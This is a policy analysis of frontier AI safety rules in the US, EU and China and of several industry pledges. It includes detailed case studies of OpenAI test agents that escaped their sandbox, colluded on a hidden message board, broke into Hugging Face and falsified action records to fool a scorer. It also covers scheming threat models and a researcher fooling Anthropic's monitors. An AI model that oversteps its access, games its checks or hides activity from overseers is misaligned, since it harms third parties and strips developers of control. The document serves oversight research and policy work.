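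Congress has passed no equivalent law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and decide which count as "covered frontier models" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). By August the administration had a framework for evaluating models and had gone through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but refused to publish it, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Outsiders can't tell what the framework requires, and smaller developers complained that they couldn't either. Still, government testers with access to classified information may well understand cyber risk better than any company does.

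### The EU's broader definition

The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which is much broader than California's catastrophic risk. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a harm that builds up over years could qualify.

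The EU's rules also cover more models than California's do. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to fulfil these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

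Companies must also look for further systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. For each risk on its list, a company must develop realistic scenarios of how the harm could occur. This is in effect a legal duty to produce threat models, and it could in principle extend to any threat discussed here.

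In practice, companies decide which risks to add to the four compulsory ones. Ten months after the Code appeared, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered only those four. OpenAI describes this document as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. It may have considered other risks and rejected them, or discussed them confidentially with regulators. Still, the result suggests that companies respond more readily to named risks than to a general instruction to look for others.

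The EU provides for more outside checking than California, at least on paper. A company that follows the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risk assessment and safeguards before placing a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Officials can therefore see the company's reasoning in some detail, but the public sees only a summary.

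The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the European Commission enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

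### How manipulation came back

Manipulation is the clearest case of a law getting a company to cover a risk it had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and in May 2026 OpenAI included the risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. California's law can't explain the change, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so the Code is by far the most likely reason.

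The law was more successful in getting manipulation named as a risk again than in getting it assessed. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and describes three tiers of model capability. For manipulation, it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" and calls the whole approach exploratory. It says that the "risk tier is subject to further research" but never describes a tier. The AI Office will have to judge whether this is enough for a risk that the Code requires companies to assess every time.

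OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring after release is only partly convincing. Before releasing a model, a developer could also measure how much conversations with it change people's opinions. Monitoring would still be necessary to find out who was using the model to persuade people, and on what scale. A sensible framework would use both. It would set a threshold for persuasive ability, as Google DeepMind's framework does, and state what the developer will do when a model reaches it.

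### China's rules

China's binding rules concentrate on services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies in 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. Catastrophic risks appear mainly in the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version appeared in September 2025. It warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. Influence over public opinion, which is still "exploratory" for OpenAI, is therefore central to China's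 binding rules, though the state mainly wants to protect its own control over information.

### The Seoul commitments

Joint pledges have no penalties, but some are worded more strongly than the laws. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which SB 53 does not require.

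The Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds and did not list the threats they had to cover. A company could technically comply by setting a threshold too high for any model to reach, or by setting none for a danger it preferred to ignore. This freedom also makes it hard to say whether Anthropic broke the commitments in February 2026, when it dropped its own promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the commitments, but Anthropic could reply that it still has thresholds and still decides what would be intolerable.

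The original sixteen signatories came from an unusually wide range of countries. They included the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

### The White House accord

The next major American pledge was narrower. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers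 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to establish control standards and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse could not establish what would happen to a company that missed a deadline (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). xAI's signature has apparently passed to SpaceX, which replaces it in the December list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

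Auditors could make this the most useful of the pledges, because outside checking is the weakest part of most company frameworks. But they need to know what to check, and by early December nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" that the companies had promised to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor. If the definition includes only hacking and weapons, the auditors will mostly re-examine risks that the frameworks already cover. A broader definition could add threats such as collusion between agents, but the auditors would then need access to records of how the companies use their own models.

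### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It names growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control and the misuse of frontier models, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the EU Code, it does not mention manipulation. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

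The declaration's most specific promise is that developers must have fail-safe mechanisms that can stop the operation of models within their control, including during training and internal use. Many other promises take effect only when a company releases a model, but this one applies before then. However, the declaration doesn't specify when a company must use these mechanisms, so a developer could keep the promise without ever using them, whatever its tests found.

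The declaration also addresses two problems that company frameworks tend to neglect. Signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and about warning signs that come before serious harm. SB 53 rarely requires a report before someone has been hurt, so sharing this information could fill a gap. For now, though, the signatories have committed only to early warning in general, and to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

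On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and noted that the declaration was still open. The Dutch government's list of 10 November added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

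The table shows which major developers had joined each text. The EU Code column uses the first list of signatories, from August 2025.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
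| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, later | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all four pledges. The two Chinese companies joined none. Both release models whose weights anyone can download, so they are among the developers the Paris text on abliteration concerns most.

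In early December several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed another text, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that the ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping people in control, and respecting human dignity. Keeping people in control is broad enough to cover both gradual and sudden losses of human influence. But it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and this aim is far too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has met it.

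## Which rules applied when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked them to hack only practice targets. Company frameworks and laws both mention autonomous hacking and loss of control, but few of their rules applied to the break-in, mostly because the rules take effect when a company releases a model or when somebody gets hurt.

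### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The behaviour began in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent (a model working through a task on its own) could not find a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Other agents found such notes and added their own, eventually creating a message board inside a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had intended to block. Around the same time, an internal team noticed one agent using the message board and other agents on the internet.

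OpenAI then missed two more chances to stop. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' access, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board, although responders had found it a week earlier.

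On 8 July agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

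OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its internal systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Investigators connected the two break-ins on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation.

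### What the outside investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large example of collusion between agents, for which the *International AI Safety Report* had found little empirical evidence earlier in 2026.

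Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Most joined anyway, though a few refused.

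The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training runs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

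The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for the number of agents are probably sound, because they searched the transcripts for a random sample of messages and found nearly all of the messages. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it changed considerably on their last visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

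### Did OpenAI's framework cover a model under test?

In its published policies, OpenAI named parts of this threat, including hacking ability and loss of control, but not agents that cooperate against their developer. The threat therefore only partly passes the first test.

A bigger problem is that the attack happened during a test. At the "High" cyber threshold, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misbehaviour only before wide use inside the company, and it is not clear that running a model in a test counts as wide use. Only the "Critical" threshold calls for safeguards during development. In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI announced stricter monitoring and security requirements for internal training and tests.

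It is debatable whether the research model had reached "Critical". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had. OpenAI's technical report partly supports them, concluding that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". But the threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in *many* well-defended critical systems, and in this attack hundreds of agents pooled their work to get into a few systems.

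On 28 July OpenAI promised to review the incident with its safety committees under the framework, but its August summary does not give the result. The framework left OpenAI largely free to decide what to do about the model that drove the attack, though it required a halt for Astra, which was not involved.

The second test, assessment, is awkward to apply here because the danger came from an assessment. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the evaluation. Companies have good reason to test models without such protections, but they need a much more secure environment when they do.

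OpenAI's published frameworks did not clearly require it to monitor these runs, and it monitored them less than some ordinary work. The company already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many large training runs and in most internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on these tests. An employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the company did not monitor its model-testing system by default.

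OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so the claim may overstate how well the monitors would catch something new. And on 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct explanation of it and time to act, but no rule requiring staff to stop the test.

### California did not require a report

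Nobody was hurt, so the only part of SB 53's reporting duty that might have applied was the one on models that deceive their developer. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed its three conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and had arguably done so outside a test designed to elicit deception. The third condition, that the incident show a materially higher catastrophic risk, seemed to them the hardest to meet.

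The August reports strengthen the case on the first condition. Agents had falsified records of actions in around 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. But the investigators found that agents had tried this only on a small scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either way on whether deceiving a company's scoring software counts as deceiving the company.

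On the second condition, the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On the third, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it revealed no greater risk. But the attack fell far short of the harm that the Act counts as catastrophic.

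At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the Act, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the falsified records sixteen days later. A spokesperson for the office later said that the Act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The public does not know whether OpenAI sent the office a report anyway, and could not find out through California's public records law.

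OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California's Attorney General has since opened an investigation, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena. These inquiries might establish what OpenAI knew in May and June, which the outside investigators could not examine.

### The EU heard early but may not have received a formal report

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which the break-in appears to be. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack.

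That defence may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on it reproduced part of the attack and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI may have had to report at least what those agents did. The public record does not show whether OpenAI or the European Commission took that view.

Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them of the incident privately before disclosing it publicly, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. They therefore heard by 21 July, at most a day after OpenAI had connected its models to the attack and well within five days. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. No public source confirms that OpenAI then filed a formal incident report, and the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late one until its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

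### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs within hours of investigating the 19 July alarm. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and it moved their weights into restricted storage. In August it announced the two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold.

The most lasting change is probably wider monitoring, which OpenAI now requires for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The company estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is the kind of stated action that was missing on 27 June, but OpenAI can change the rule, and nobody outside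 the company has a right to check that staff follow it.

One could argue that the system worked. OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after identifying its own role, though it had no clear legal duty to. It gave outsiders over a thousand unredacted transcripts, accepted costly delays and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It also paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its rivals did not match the pause. Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

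The less favourable reading is that OpenAI made these changes only after its models had harmed another company and its own staff had seen warnings in May, June and early July. It is also unclear how much the attack contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the framework already required it to act on Astra. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting independent researchers, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

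OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack once it knew what had happened, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. OpenAI was slower to disclose another case. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and filled it with roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

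## Who oversees models used only inside the company?

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so rules that take effect at release did not apply to it. Every frontier model goes through a period before release when such rules don't apply, and some models are never released. Several company policies and California's law now address internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it. But companies don't need outside approval for it, and the public may first hear of a model weeks or months after staff have come to rely on it.

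### How internal use could end in catastrophe

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) set out the threat model in detail in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They first argue that because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, a company has good reason to use a model that can do research to develop the next one. This helps a leading company get further ahead, and the company gains less if rivals can use the model too. It may therefore keep its best models to itself, possibly for as long as it uses them.

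Models also face fewer restrictions inside a company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

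Stix and colleagues, and Anthropic in its own policy, describe a loss of control that could go roughly like this:

1. Training gives a model a goal that its developers did not intend, and the model conceals it. Researchers call this scheming.
2. The model passes its tests, and staff put it to work on AI research, perhaps including safety research.
3. It uses its access to gather resources, distort the evidence about its safety, or influence how the company trains its successor.
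4. Its successors do more of the work and people understand less of it, until nobody can reliably correct them.

Even without a scheming model, a company whose AI does most of its research could advance so fast that it gains abilities nobody outside has prepared for. Stix and colleagues worry that it could then accumulate economic and political power before any government noticed. (The threat model on seizing power, discussed later, includes misuse of such models by a company's own leaders.) If the leaders mean well, governments would still have less time to prepare for dangers such as new kinds of cyberattack.

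The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Companies already use models heavily for AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Models have also evaded their developers' controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited internal use, that got around restrictions on outside access and disguised a credential to slip it past a security scanner. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not captured these failures, and the company paused access. But the model was trying too hard to finish its assigned tasks, whereas step 1 requires a model that pursues a secret goal of its own.

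Anthropic's August risk report argues that misalignment the company knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use of its models than through customers' use. Earlier in the year, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

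### How much research have models automated?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether models could replace its research staff or have doubled the pace of AI progress. Both are hard to measure because staff can't see how fast they would have progressed without AI, and standard tests of a model's ability to work alone have become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement in February was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

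By August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It declared its threshold met in November. That same month, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to a headline on EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level. So two leading developers said they had crossed a line for automated research, and neither company's policy called for a halt at that point.

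Outsiders would probably notice an acceleration in AI progress late, because they mostly judge progress by released models, while the models doing the research may still be used only inside the company. Anthropic made its own announcement in a document for investors, and no AI safety law required it to tell the public.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four texts as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress. They found three gaps in all four. First, it is unclear which internal uses are covered. Second, companies assess models at set points, but internal models can change continuously as staff retrain them and connect them to other systems. Third, regulators lack the information to know even what to ask about. Kwon and Casper trace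 these gaps to product law, which assumes that harm comes after a company has developed and sold a product.

The EU's rules are broad but unclear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or "put into service", yet it defines putting into service to include a company's own use. A model that writes code for the next training run is arguably both part of research and in service. The European Commission's new enforcement powers do not clarify the boundary. The Code of Practice helps by requiring companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. However, the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need reassessment, and it must give the AI Office a detailed report only when it releases the model. For an internal model, it only has to supply its general policy.

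California's law is clearer because it explicitly addresses internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensive" internal use, one of the terms that determine when its rules apply. It also doesn't specify which changes to a model require an update between summaries. The office receives no test data and cannot independently check what a company tells it.

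In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reports. If the state wins, a judge could impose specific controls on internal testing, which SB 53 does not do. But the order would apply only to OpenAI, and would come after the escapes had happened.

New York's law requires the same quarterly summaries and leaves the same terms undefined. It also requires developers to register, so officials will know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are using. Kwon and Casper note that the law's scope is limited to New York and that it does not protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is especially important for internal models, because a company's staff may be the only people who see one misbehave. The state's Department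 of Financial Services might be able to use its rule-making powers to clarify what "extensive" use means.

The bill in Congress, which has not passed, would let federal officials demand code, training data and model weights from developers that have released nothing. Its penalties are much narrower because they depend on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the developer.

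Stix and colleagues were more optimistic about the law. They reviewed over 20 legal texts in 2025 and concluded that "deploy" could usually be read to include more than a public release. A court might well agree, but a regulator can't make that argument about a model it doesn't know exists.

### What companies promise

Anthropic has the most precise rule. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no deadline for this determination, which could come long after staff begin to use the model. Anthropic's regular risk reports must also cover models that meet this description, including, at a minimum, any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also discuss whether its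 decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

In August this produced a public account of "Model 2", a model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. Anthropic used both heavily for its own work and had no plan to release Model 2. The risk report also included some embarrassing admissions, including one, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, about unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic can redact a report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep the public safe, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

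OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitors detect a model reaching the internet, they alert security staff and automatically pause the work. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

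An escape in September shows why the instruction matters as much as the 35 seconds. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI responded far better than it had to the warnings in May and June, although most of the delay came after the investigation had begun.

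A model deployed inside OpenAI can use the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of real coding work. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use its coding tool must generally have a second system check risky actions. OpenAI says it monitors everything frontier models do during internal deployment, looking especially for attempts to send data out of the company.

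These controls are specific enough for an outside inspector to check, but OpenAI has not promised to tell anyone when a new model enters internal use. It investigates failures of its safeguards even if they cause no harm, and discloses them when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. If employees disagree, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on a framework to put this into practice.

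Google DeepMind promises less detail. In 2025 it added reviews of large-scale internal use to its framework, but it carries out those reviews itself, so the reviews alone give outsiders no information.

All three companies therefore name the threat and say they assess it, but their stated actions are weaker. Anthropic's most definite duty is to publish, and OpenAI can change its November practices at any time. The fourth test, outside checking, depends on whom the companies invite.

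### METR's review of Anthropic

The main outside check so far is METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report. On 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

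This agreement is worrying. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks ability gets weaker with each more capable model, and Anthropic uses its models to build more capable ones. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to take most of the company's facts on trust. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments, which suggests that the veto did little harm this time. The reviewers expect better terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators. METR's separate review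 of automated research, published in November, already drew on much more confidential data.

METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That is reassuring as long as models write down their plans honestly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts.

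Timing is another weakness. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the October review appeared 97 days later. By then, Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5. A review this late can improve the next risk report, but it can't inform the decision to start using a model.

OpenAI may offer faster oversight. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work from a secure site inside the company to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors already on site could see a model before staff depend on it, if OpenAI includes that model in their work.

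### When would an outsider first hear of a new model?

The table shows when a company would have to tell someone outside about a new model it puts into internal use on day 0, assuming nothing goes wrong.

| Source of the rule | Who hears | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | The public, with redactions | Day 30 if Anthropic judges on day 0 that the model is significantly riskier than those it has analysed; later if the judgement comes later; possibly never if it makes no such judgement |
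| California's SB 53 | State officials, in confidence | By about day 90 on the standard schedule, if the company has assessed the risk from using the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials, in confidence | By about day 90, on similar terms |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Before the model goes on the market; no fixed day if it never does |
| OpenAI's November account | Nobody | No fixed day |
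| Google DeepMind's extended reviews | Nobody | No fixed day |

An incident could bring some of these dates forward, because the state laws set much shorter deadlines for reporting certain incidents. But someone has to discover the incident first, and many incidents do not qualify.

For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before publishing the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (2026) on 7 April, so internal use had begun by 24 February. If the company had judged the model significantly riskier on 24 February, its current rule would have required it to publish an analysis by 26 March, 12 days before the system card came out. If it had reached that judgement on 8 March or later, the system card would have been on time. The same six weeks of internal use could therefore comply with the rule or break it, depending on the date of a judgement that outsiders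 can't see.

On California's standard schedule, a summary could have arrived as late as 25 May, almost seven weeks after the public read the system card. The state's quarterly reports are more useful for models that companies never release. Model 2 was in internal use by 15 July, and the public heard of it on 14 August, at least 30 days later. Without Anthropic's own policy, no law would have required it to tell the public about Model 2.

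The public may also know that a model exists without knowing much about how it behaves. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. This was the long-running model that evaded its controls, but the public did not learn about those failures until 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI had fixed the problems it found and restored limited access.

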